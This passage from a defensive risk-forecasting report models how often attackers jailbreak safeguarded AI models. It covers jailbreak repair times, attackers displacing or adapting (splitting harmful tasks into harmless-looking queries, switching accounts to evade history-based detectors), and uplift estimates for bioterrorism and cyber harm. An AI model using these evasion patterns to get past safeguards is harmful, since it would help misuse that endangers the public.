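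According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 report suggests that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels. If so, a discovery rate based only on the bounty would be too low for the most capable attackers. The better rate depends on which attackers the forecast covers, so a developer could run the simulation once with the bounty's rate and once with AISI's.

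Discoveries are hard to count. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Variants that exploit the same weakness should count as one discovery if a single fix stops them all, and as separate discoveries if each needs its own fix. The article also argues that developers need better ways for outside researchers to report what they find. Poor reporting channels lengthen the time to fix because a developer can't start until it hears about the problem.

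### Data on repair

Computing time is a small part of the time needed for a repair. In 2025 Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to train a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, but deploying it could take days. If an attack revealed a fundamental weakness, the company expected to need weeks or months to develop a new kind of defence. Under its plan, the speed of the response could also depend on how widely known the jailbreak was, so a public jailbreak might be fixed faster than the private ones were.

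The training method comes from *Rapid Response* (2024), by Peng and colleagues. When someone reports a jailbreak, a language model writes many variations on it, and the developer trains a classifier to recognise them. Anthropic tried this on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. A classifier trained on variations of the older half cut the attack success rate on the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. It also wrongly blocked more harmless material, with the false positive rate on one set of difficult biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%.

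A fix of this kind makes a jailbreak less reliable but may not end it. If each attempt independently had a 0.53% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 130 attempts. The simulation can therefore lower the success rate after a fix instead of setting it to zero. Peng and colleagues also stress that the approach works only if the developer finds jailbreaks before attackers exploit them and updates its system quickly. They add that some methods work much better than others against attacks unlike the reported ones.

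When jailbreaks are rare, a developer gets few chances to measure its repair times. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes that when a red-teamer finds a jailbreak, the developer edits it to make many variations, gives each to a different red-teamer, and sees how well its patching stops them. The paper's hypothetical developer patches its system every 24 hours. A simulation based on that figure would be far too optimistic for a company whose fixes sometimes take weeks.

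Software security has longer records, which also show that a few repairs take much longer than the rest. *A Survey of Microarchitectural Side-channel Vulnerabilities, Attacks and Defenses in Cryptography* (2021) examined two widely used encryption libraries. Their developers fixed about half of the flaws before publication and more than 80% within a month of disclosure, but the slowest repair took 198 days. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (2024), a study of flaws in smartphone chips, cites research in which web developers took seven days or less to fix half of the flaws reported through bounties. The Firefox and Chrome teams took up to 80 days on average.

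The shape of the distribution of these times is more useful than the times themselves. An AI developer should be faster because it can update its own servers without waiting for customers to install anything. But after blocking one jailbreak, it often can't tell whether a slightly different version still works, whereas a programmer can usually tell when a bug is gone.

### Which inputs matter most

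The developer can find out which inputs are worth measuring better by changing one at a time and leaving the others at their middle values. With every input at its middle value, the forecast is 80 successful accounts in an ordinary month (one without a shared jailbreak) and an average of 172 over all months.

| Input and its range | Ordinary month | Average over all months |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accounts, 800 to 5,000 | 32 to 200 | 69 to 430 |
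| Attempts per account, 20 to 125 | 36 to 156 | 133 to 241 |
| Mean success per attempt, 0.033% to 0.3% | 31 to 177 | 128 to 259 |
| Chance of a shared jailbreak in a month, 2% to 30% | 80 | 98 to 356 |
| Share of adversarial accounts that benefit, 10% to 100% | 80 | 92 to 272 |

The number of adversarial accounts has the largest effect on the results for both ordinary months and all months. In ordinary months, the success rate per attempt matters almost as much. Over all months, the frequency of shared jailbreaks matters more than the success rate, because with inputs at their middle values, months with a shared jailbreak account for 100 of the 172 incidents expected on average. A developer that studied only ordinary months would conclude that shared jailbreaks had no effect on its forecast, and might spend its whole budget on measuring the success rate more precisely.

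The ranking of the inputs depends on the ranges chosen for them, so those ranges should be equally cautious. If the developer had allowed for 100,000 adversarial accounts, as its audit does, the number of adversarial accounts would have mattered far more than any other input. If it had been unjustifiably confident that there were between 900 and 1,100, the same input would have seemed unimportant.

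Changing one input at a time also misses the combined effect of several high inputs. With 5,000 adversarial accounts and a 30% chance of a shared jailbreak, the average is 890 incidents a month, but adding the two separate increases to the starting value of 172 gives only about 614. The full simulation avoids this error because it changes all the inputs at once, so the developer should take the forecast from the simulation and use the table to decide what to measure next.

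## Allowing for attackers who respond to safeguards

The simulation in the previous section drew the number of adversarial accounts, their attempts and their success rate from fixed ranges. On a real service, all three depend partly on the safeguards. When a jailbreak stops working, some attackers give up, some keep trying for longer, and others switch to a different method, account or developer. A forecast of harm under new safeguards can therefore be far too high or far too low if it changes only the success rate.

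### Who finds an attack worth trying

In the simplest model, an attacker tries if

chance of success × value of success > cost of trying

where the cost includes fees, time and the risk of getting caught. In the example, about 4% of adversarial accounts succeed in a month, so an attacker has to value success at more than 25 times the cost. If a better classifier cuts the chance to 1%, the required ratio rises to 100. Someone whose attempts cost $50 a month would have to value success at $5,000 instead of $1,250, and everyone with a ratio between 25 and 100 stops trying.

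The forecast depends heavily on how these ratios vary among people who misuse AI, which nobody has measured. The table starts from 40 incidents a month and 1,000 accounts with ratios above 25.

| Number of accounts above a given ratio | Accounts left | Incidents a month at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 are above 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Halves each time the ratio quadruples | 500 | 5 |
| Halves each time the ratio doubles | 250 | 2.5 |

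In the last row, reducing the success rate to a quarter cuts incidents to a sixteenth, because fewer people try and a smaller share of them succeed. Raising the cost of trying from $50 to $200 would drive away the same 750 accounts, but the other 250 would still succeed 4% of the time, causing 10 incidents. In both cases, the people who remain are those who most want to succeed, so the average harm per incident may rise as the number of incidents falls.

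A public jailbreak has the opposite effect. If it gives everyone a 50% chance of success, the required ratio drops to 2. If the pattern in the last row still holds at that ratio, an attack would be worthwhile for 12,500 accounts, and 6,250 would succeed. The earlier simulation produced only about 500 successes from 1,000 accounts in such a month because it didn't include newcomers. Many people would not hear of the jailbreak before the developer fixed it, so 6,250 is probably too high, but 500 may be much too low.

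The number of attempts also depends on the safeguards. With the Beta(0.1, 99.9) distribution used earlier, each failure is evidence that the request is hard, and after K failures the next attempt's chance of success is 0.1/(100 + K). An attacker who values success at 1,500 times the cost of one attempt should stop after about 50 failures. If the developer halved the average success rate by changing the distribution to Beta(0.1, 199.9), that attacker would not start. An attacker who values success at 5,000 times the cost of one attempt would stop after 300 failures instead of 400.

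Real attackers don't know their chances of success, so they act on rumours and their own early results. A safeguard nobody has noticed lowers the success rate without deterring anyone, and a false report of a working jailbreak can attract people to a well-protected model. Hobbyists may prefer a harder target. The rule is more useful for finding the direction of a change than for predicting its size.

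### What happened when payment cards got chips

Some of the best records of how criminals respond to a new safeguard come from payment cards. A chip produces a different code for each payment, which makes the card much harder to copy than one with a magnetic stripe. But the chip gives no protection when someone types the card number into a website.

The United Kingdom introduced chip-and-PIN cards between October 2003 and early 2006. According to Sullivan, in *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards*, losses from lost and stolen cards began to fall in 2005, but losses from remote purchases (online, by post or by phone) rose from £183 million that year to £328 million in 2008. Even losses from counterfeit cards rose, from £97 million to £170 million, because the new cards still had magnetic stripes and criminals could use copies abroad. Total losses peaked at £610 million in 2008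 and fell to £341 million by 2011, after more of mainland Europe switched to chips and more online shops added an identity check.

The Netherlands kept magnetic stripes on payment cards longer than most of its neighbours, and its losses from copied cards rose from €2.5 million in 2005 to more than €35 million in 2009. An AI developer that strengthens its safeguards later than its competitors could similarly see the adversarial share of its users rise, even though it has changed nothing itself.

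In the United States, chip payments grew from 3.2% of the value of in-person card payments in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) gives the Federal Reserve's estimates of fraud in both years.

| US card fraud | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |

Criminals moving online may explain only part of the increase in remote fraud, because remote spending also grew. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) makes this point about the United Kingdom, where remote spending was growing quickly and fraud would have grown with it even at a constant rate. In the United States, the remote fraud rate rose from 15.5 to 18.7 cents per $100. At the 2015 rate, higher spending would explain about $0.4 billion of the $1.17 billion increase.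 The remaining $0.8 billion is close to the fall in in-person fraud, though that doesn't prove that the same criminals were responsible.

A longer series weakens the case further. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found that the remote fraud rate for debit cards on networks such as Visa and Mastercard rose faster in the two years before the switch to chips than in the two years after. Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less reason to move to remote fraud, because magnetic stripes still worked and many purchases needed no PIN. Remote payments were also better protected than they had been in other countries a decade earlier. Later figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City fit the first explanation. In 2023, in-person fraud on those networks still cost 14.2 cents per $100, compared with 0.7 cents in the European Economic Area.

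The amount of displacement therefore seems to depend on how completely a safeguard closes the old route and how well the alternatives are defended. Customers can remain exposed even when every technical route is well defended. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) credits stronger identity checks with reducing card fraud, but describes criminals targeting payments exempt from those checks and tricking customers into approving fraudulent ones. In the United Kingdom, UK Finance reports that losses from impersonation and invoice scams fell to record lows in 2025, while purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs.

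### A game between a filter and a spammer

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes this kind of contest mathematically. A spammer can alter a message to get it past a filter, but each change has a cost. The spammer therefore makes the cheapest set of changes that works, and only if it costs less than the message is worth. The defender works out which changes such a spammer would make and adjusts the filter to allow for them.

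The test used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The spammer could add up to 20 words to each spam message.

| Filter and messages | Spam missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard filter, original spam | 94 | 2 |
| Standard filter, altered spam | 481 | 2 |
| Adjusted filter, altered spam | 93 | 0 |

The standard filter went from catching 80% of spam to catching none. Anyone who estimated the amount of spam from the number of messages the filter caught would have concluded that spam had disappeared, when all of it was getting through. An AI developer could make the same mistake after attackers learn what its detector flags.

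The adjusted filter's recovery is less reassuring than it looks, because its designers knew the spammer's costs and options exactly. It also did worse when the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead of adding new ones, missing 164 messages. (The standard filter missed 408.)

When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. This happened because words that helped the spammer in one round were treated as signs of spam in the next, fell out of use, and then became helpful again. A detector in this kind of contest has no single long-run sensitivity for a forecaster to estimate.

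### Deterrence and displacement

A fall in detected misuse can mean that attackers gave up, avoided detection, or moved to another service. Suppose the developer in the example starts checking identities when people sign up, and the number of adversarial accounts in its records falls from 1,000 to 400. Of the 600 people who seem to have left, 200 gave up, 250 returned under borrowed identities that the developer hasn't noticed, and 150 moved to a competitor. The monthly success rate is still 4% on the developer's service but 10% on the competitor's.

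| What is counted | Adversarial accounts | Incidents a month |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's records | 400 | 16 |
| The developer's service | 650 | 26 |
| Both services | 800 | 41 |

The developer would report that incidents had fallen from 40 to 16, but the true number on its service is 26. The total across both services has risen slightly, even though 200 people gave up.

Deterring attackers lowers the total harm for the chat app, the developer and the public. If attackers switch to new accounts instead, only the number in the records falls. If they move from the chat app to the coding agent, the chat app's total falls but the developer's does not. If they move to a competitor, the developer's total falls, but harm to the public falls only if the competitor's model is less useful to attackers or better protected.

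Public reports hint at each kind of movement. OpenAI (2025) linked attempts to build malware to a Russian-language operator who managed several ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that returned after the company had disrupted it and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had disrupted the same group that Anthropic later flagged.

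These cases show that attackers use several accounts and models, but not that a safeguard made them do so. Someone may use two models because each is better at a different job. The life-science platform mentioned earlier, which sent a competing model the requests that Claude would refuse, is clearer evidence of displacement. A single company can't tell an attacker who has given up from one who has moved to a competitor, so developers would need to compare records to measure how common displacement is.

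### When attackers avoid suspicious requests

Attackers can also stay on the same service and change their method. For example, they can split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions, which becomes more attractive as protection against jailbreaks improves. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of how much such an attacker gains and how easily a developer could notice the attack.

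The test needed questions that a weak model without safeguards couldn't answer, that a strong model with safeguards would refuse, and that a strong model without safeguards could answer. An AI model wrote thousands of candidates, and only about 1% passed all three filters, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity. The researchers treated an answer as correct if three strong models agreed on it.

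A simulated attacker could then use the weak model and make up to 12 calls to a strong one for each question. The table shows the share of biology questions answered correctly. The jailbreak column gives the best result from four methods, and the last column gives the result from an improved version of the splitting method.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Task split |
|---|---|---|---|
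| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks far better than the other models, but an attacker who split up the questions still got correct answers to half of them. When attackers can choose their method, the relevant success rate is that of the most effective method available to them, which may not be the one the developer tested.

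The jump from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the gain in useful help. GPT-5 scored only 1.3% on direct questions because it refused almost all of them, whereas the weak model alone scored about 25%, roughly what guessing among four options would give. Choosing the right option is also much easier than carrying out a biological project. Splitting the task helped less on the cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them. The models tested are also now more than a year old.

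Brown and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. A standard detector that read one prompt at a time scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

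The researchers then tried detectors that use an account's history. The system saved up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts out of as many as 400 from each simulated user, and a model judged them together. This raised the score on split tasks from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small model and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger one. False positives still rose sharply when most of an attacker's prompts were unrelated to the harmful task.

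An AUC of 0.86 is an improvement, but it would help little in finding one adversarial account in 100,000. If the suspicion scores of benign and adversarial accounts followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC and a false positive rate of 0.1% would catch only about 6% of adversarial accounts. It might do better on a real service, because the benign users in the test were also asking technical questions, while most real users never mention biology. But it might also do worse, because the researchers trained it on the same attacks it had to find.

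Tracking history also requires the developer to recognise the same person over time. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could switch accounts, but note that each new account takes effort and may create a suspicious pattern. They suggest making disposable accounts harder to obtain, for example through stronger identity or payment checks. Under the entry rule, this increases the effort and expense of trying, even when it doesn't improve detection.

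### Why past traffic is a poor guide after a change

Suppose the example's stricter classifier has run for a year, and the developer has accurate records showing 250 adversarial accounts and an average of 2.5 incidents a month. Because the classifier also blocks many harmless requests, the developer considers returning to the old one, which let 4% of adversarial accounts succeed. Multiplying 250 by 4% gives a forecast of 10 incidents a month, which equals the developer's limit. But the old classifier would make attacks worthwhile again for the 750 people who had stopped trying, and incidents would return to 40 a month.

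The forecast failed because it treated the low adversarial share as a fact about the users, when the classifier had caused it. Another year of records would not have helped, because it would contain no evidence about how people behave under a weaker classifier. Dalvi and colleagues similarly note that methods for updating a model on gradually changing data allow for change over time, but not for change that depends on the classifier itself.

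Records that span several changes in safeguards can also mislead. Developers tend to tighten safeguards when attacks increase, so months with strict safeguards may have more incidents than months with lax ones. An analyst who fits a statistical model to those months could conclude that safeguards cause misuse.

Early results after a change are unreliable too, because attackers need time to respond. UK card fraud losses peaked about two years after the deadline for chip cards. People who misuse AI probably adapt much faster, since they can share a new prompt in seconds, but low misuse in the first few weeks may still mean only that attackers haven't found another method yet. Recorded misuse for those weeks will also be too low until late labels arrive.

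### Four remedies and what they cost

The developer can run the forecast under several stress scenarios, each with a specific attacker response, instead of assuming that nobody responds. The table shows these forecasts for the cut in success from 4% to 1%, assuming that the number of willing attackers halves each time the required ratio doubles.

| Scenario | Accounts | Chance of success | Incidents a month |
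|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Attackers leave if success is no longer worth the cost | 250 | 1% | 2.5 |
| They find another method that works 3% of the time | 750 | 3% | 22.5 |
| 1,000 attackers also arrive from a competitor | 1,250 | 1% | 12.5 |
| A jailbreak that works half the time becomes public | 12,500 | 50% | 6,250 |

The calculations take little effort, but choosing the scenarios takes judgement, and the table doesn't show how likely each one is. A developer that insisted on staying within its limit in the last row might never release a model, but leaving that row out would mean ignoring the scenario that could do the most damage.

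**Continuous red-teaming.** Repeating the attack tests after each change keeps the estimated success rate up to date, if the testers are allowed to switch methods as real attackers would. The main expense is skilled labour. The example's test took 20,000 attempts and produced about 20 real successes, so a repeat could detect a doubling of the success rate but probably not a 25% rise. Detecting smaller changes would require many more attempts and more reading by experts. Red-teaming also can't measure deterrence, because the testers are paid to keep going when a real attacker would give up.

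**Holding back some detectors.** A developer can run a detector silently, counting the accounts it flags without acting on those flags. In the model by Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer changes only the features that the filter uses, so a silent detector that relies on different evidence should lose less sensitivity. If the usual detectors flag fewer accounts after a change but the silent one does not, attackers are probably evading detection. If both counts fall, more attackers have probably left.

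Leaving the silent detector's flags unacted on allows harm that the developer could have prevented. If the detector finds 100 adversarial accounts that the others miss, and 4% of them succeed, the developer allows four incidents a month to get a better measurement. That may be reasonable for spam, but it would be indefensible for biological weapons. For severe harms, the developer would have to act on every credible flag and accept that attackers may learn from its response.

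**Time-limited forecasts.** A forecast can have an expiry date, and can expire sooner if the developer changes a safeguard, releases a more capable model or learns of a public jailbreak. This stops people from relying on an estimate of ε after the conditions behind it have changed. However, the developer has to repeat tests and audits, which sometimes delays a release.

Regularly retraining spam filters is similarly expensive. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a group of classifiers that can detect when its performance may be slipping and retrain itself. In tests on blog spam, this greatly reduced the number of retrainings. A developer could likewise renew its forecast when warning signs appear, but the forecast would still need a fixed expiry date in case attackers adapted without triggering any of those signs.

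## Turning incident counts into harm and a release decision

Suppose that each month 40 accounts get a useful harmful answer, one of their owners goes on to hurt somebody, and the average loss is $50,000. The yearly harm is then $600,000. If three quarters of those attackers would have succeeded just as well without the model, the uplift is $150,000. A developer can estimate the harm from scams and other common crimes this way because victims, banks and police record the losses.

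The method fails for a weapon that takes months to build, because nobody has records to average and a single useful answer may contribute almost nothing. For such harms, the developer has to estimate how much the model's answers improve an attacker's chance of finishing.

### Treating safeguards as a delay

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer and colleagues, gives a way to make that estimate. Its uplift model covers novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and treats safeguards as something that slows them down. Someone who has to search for a jailbreak before each answer gets less done in a month and may give up before finishing.

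A forecaster needs five inputs:

1. the number of attempts per year, a, where an attempt means more than two weeks of work
2. the average damage from a successful attempt, D
3. how long attackers are willing to keep working
4. the chance of success after a given time, both with no model and with an unguarded model that answers everything
5. the extra time that safeguards and account bans cost an attacker

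Experts on the threat estimate most of these. Tests of the model's abilities inform the unguarded success rates, and red-teamers measure the delay. The harm is then

yearly harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds and f(t) describes how common attempts of that length are. The integral is the average chance of success. The forecaster calculates the yearly harm with no model and again with the safeguarded model, and the difference is the uplift.

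Suppose attackers make ten attempts a year, half lasting one month and half lasting six.

| | Success after one month | Success after six months | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0% | 1% | 0.05D |
| Unguarded model | 1% | 5% | 0.30D |
| Model with safeguards | 0% | 2% | 0.10D |

With no model, five attempts a year have a 1% chance each, which gives 0.05 successes. An unguarded model would add 0.25D to the yearly harm, and the safeguarded one adds 0.05D, so the safeguards remove 80% of the uplift. (The paper's equation for harm with no model contains the success curve for the unguarded model, which must be a misprint, because the definitions call for the no-model curve. Taken literally, it would give an uplift of minus 0.20D here, as if releasing the model made the world safer.)

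The safeguarded row follows from the unguarded one and the delay. Clymer and colleagues assume that an attacker makes the same requests either way but takes longer over them:

p with safeguards (working time + evasion time) = p unguarded (working time)

Suppose an attacker using the unguarded model makes one request every 0.75 days, and getting past the safeguards adds 1.25 days to each request. With safeguards, the attacker can make 90 requests in six months, which would take 2.25 months without them. If the unguarded success rate rises steadily from 1% at one month to 5% at six, the attacker's chance of success after six months with safeguards is 2%, the unguarded rate at 2.25 months. After one month with safeguards, the attacker has made 15 requests, equivalent to about 11 days of unguarded work. This is below the assumed two-week minimum for success, so the chance of success is zero.

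### Measuring the delay from bans

Banning testers during a red-teaming exercise leaves them less time to look for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the testers' accounts open, telling them when the developer would have banned them, and adding a time penalty to their scores so that they still have a reason to avoid bans.

A second team measures how large the penalty should be by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts adjust the result for methods the team can't legally try, such as using a stolen identity. The developer needs to repeat this test only when its identity checks change.

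In the example, suppose that one day of the 1.25-day delay per request comes from searching for prompts that work. The other quarter of a day comes from bans, because attackers lose an account every 20 requests and need five days to replace it. Without bans, an attacker could make about 103 requests in six months instead of 90, which would raise the chance of success from 2% to about 2.3% and the uplift from 0.05D to 0.063D. Bans therefore help, but much less than the other safeguards do.

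Frequent safeguard updates cause another problem for the test. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on the whole list of requests in one afternoon, before the next daily update blocks it, whereas a real attacker might benefit from only a few answers a day. The paper's hypothetical developer therefore updates its safeguards during the test after every three successful requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

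### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list the assumptions behind the uplift model:

1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Attempts are independent.
4. The model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded model.
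6. They aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from more.

The paper concedes that some of these assumptions are false but argues that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. The second assumption is the most doubtful, because people may attempt more attacks once a model makes success more likely. If the safeguarded model raised the number of attempts from ten to 20, yearly harm would be 0.20D and the uplift would triple to 0.15D. The no-model figure has to stay at ten attempts, and doubling it too would understate the uplift as 0.10D.

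The fourth assumption fails if the model helps an attacker choose a deadlier weapon, because that raises D. The fifth fails if attackers split their requests into harmless-looking parts. Dependence between attempts matters less here, since it makes bad years worse without changing the average.

Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think an uncertain model is usually better than none, but advise caution when a safety argument depends heavily on its details. They also warn that very conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Because the inputs are multiplied together, doubling three of them to be safe makes the estimate eight times as high.

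### If all the safeguards fail at once

A universal jailbreak could remove the delay overnight, but the harm would come later, because attackers would still need time to use the answers. Clymer and colleagues simulate this with attempts that start at random times and safeguards that all stop working at a chosen moment. Attackers who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the pace they would have without safeguards.

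In the worked example, someone three months into a six-month attempt has made as much progress as they would have made in about five weeks without safeguards. If the safeguards then fail for the remaining three months, the final chance of success is 3.5%, compared with 2% if they had held and 5% if they had never existed.

In the published simulation, risk crossed the developer's limit three months after the jailbreak appeared. The hypothetical developer has promised to respond within one month, by repairing its safeguards or, if it can't, by restricting access to the model. It would therefore have two months to spare.

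The margin depends on example settings, and the authors call the choice of one month arbitrary. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, although a public jailbreak would attract newcomers. The month begins only when the developer notices the problem. Still, Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows that a developer can withdraw a model without waiting for a fix.

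A one-month response would come too late for harms that take days instead of months, such as an attack using a single working exploit. Clymer and colleagues leave those harms as an open problem.

### Why rare disasters dominate the total

D is an average over successful attacks, which may differ enormously in the harm they cause. Suppose that out of 1,000 successful attacks, 990 cost $10,000 each, nine cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion. The average is about $1 million, and the worst attack accounts for 98% of the total. A developer with records of 100 randomly chosen attacks would have a 90% chance of missing the worst one. If it did, it would typically estimate the average at about $19,000, more than 50 times too low.

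Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. A common example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that harm exceeds x is

(minimum harm ÷ x)^α

A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, the worst 1% of events cause 10% of the expected harm. If α is 1.1, they cause about 66%. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite unless something caps the harm, so the forecast depends on where the forecaster puts the cap.

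Epidemics seem to follow this pattern. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the non-profit research organisation GovAI, compares several estimates of the average death toll of epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people. Most fall between 1 million and 4.5 million. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million lowers the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The expected harm therefore varies by a factor of about two to four depending on how likely the forecaster thinks the largest epidemics are. Forecasters whom Righetti consulted thought human-caused epidemics of that size were far less likely than the historical record implies.

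Cyberattacks have a similar tail. Two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread around the world in 2017, and an accidental kill switch stopped WannaCry after seven hours. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a July 2026 GovAI report by Halstead and Righetti, puts the damage from worst-case versions of the two attacks at about $100 billion. Some scenarios have no precedent. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a blackout affecting around 100 million Americans for about a week, which would be four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a power grid.

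The distribution chosen to model losses can understate the rare, very large ones. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) uses a log-normal distribution for losses from cyber incidents and acknowledges that it understates the most extreme losses. A developer that fits such a distribution to ordinary incidents should estimate the harm from disasters separately and add it to the total.

### GovAI's estimate for bioterrorism

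Clymer and colleagues take the number of attempts as given. Righetti tries to estimate it, for individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. The calculation multiplies six factors:

1. how many people have the education and money
2. what fraction could make a virus in a laboratory
3. what fraction of those could also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding detection
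4. what fraction would try in a given year
5. the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people
6. how many people such an epidemic would kill

Righetti makes separate estimates for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science or engineering degrees, and everyone else. The estimates compare a baseline with a hypothetical future AI system. In a controlled trial, the system would have to enable another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus. It would also have to help them write attack plans that a panel of judges rated satisfactory.

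| | Baseline | With the AI system, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make a known virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| 90% range for expected deaths | 146 to 35,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold because Righetti assumes that most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than trained biologists. The extra 12,000 deaths a year are equivalent to about $100 billion. If the system could also help discover new viruses, expected deaths would rise to about 52,000.

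These figures are for a model without safeguards, so they correspond to the 0.25D in the worked example. If safeguards removed 80% of the uplift, as in that example, about 2,400 extra deaths a year would remain.

The least certain factor is how many people would try. Righetti compares public records of ricin, a poison, with specialists' views. The United States has had about eight public ricin incidents this century, but some specialists believe that more than ten people a year intend to use the poison. Historical records may therefore understate intent by a factor of 30.

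The factors also reinforce one another. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the laboratory success rate of science and engineering graduates rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of attempts rises to one per million people. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. An uplift model that holds attempts fixed leaves out this interaction.

Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work. Their median estimate was that expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 8,000 a year, which is close to Righetti's. But they had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be.

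The headline figures are also medians across many simulations, and the distribution of simulated values is heavy-tailed. If that distribution is roughly log-normal, the mean for the AI scenario is about four times the median, or nearly 60,000 deaths. Under a hypothetical limit of 20,000 estimated deaths a year, a regulator who used the median would allow the system, and one who used the mean would forbid it. Anyone who sets a numerical limit therefore has to specify whether it applies to the median or the mean.

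### Models of cyber misuse

Cybercrime is common enough to provide some data, but even the harm without AI is hard to estimate. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviews 27 earlier estimates and combines three sources of evidence. It counts direct losses, the cost of responding and spending on defence, but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. Its estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The losses Americans reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. A model that increased global cybercrime by 1% would add between $1 billion and $10 billion in damage a year.

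In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to state espionage. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. They then asked how each factor would change if an AI system could solve test problems of a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one kind of attack, ransomware against a small company, and AI models playing the part of experts made them for all nine kinds.

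In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than with no AI. The increase came mostly from additional attackers in some scenarios and mostly from more successful or more damaging attacks in others.

Part of the apparent fall in harm in two of the scenarios came from cutting off the heavy tail of the estimates. The simulated experts thought AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the typical outcome stays the same. In the human experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario, the tails grew heavier as the assumed AI became more capable, and the estimated increases in total risk were much larger, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

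Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their risk models leave out most of what defenders might do in response, and AI has advanced since. They also estimated that a system able to solve every problem in their two benchmarks would pose a significantly higher risk. By July 2026 leading models had reached about 93% on one of the benchmarks but not on the other.

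Some critics doubt the link between benchmarks and harm. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about the method on the forum LessWrong, guesses that researchers would get better estimates by asking experts directly about yearly harm, especially if the experts know more about a model than its scores. Asking directly may give a better total, but if two experts' answers differed, researchers couldn't tell whether they disagreed about the number of attackers or about the damage.

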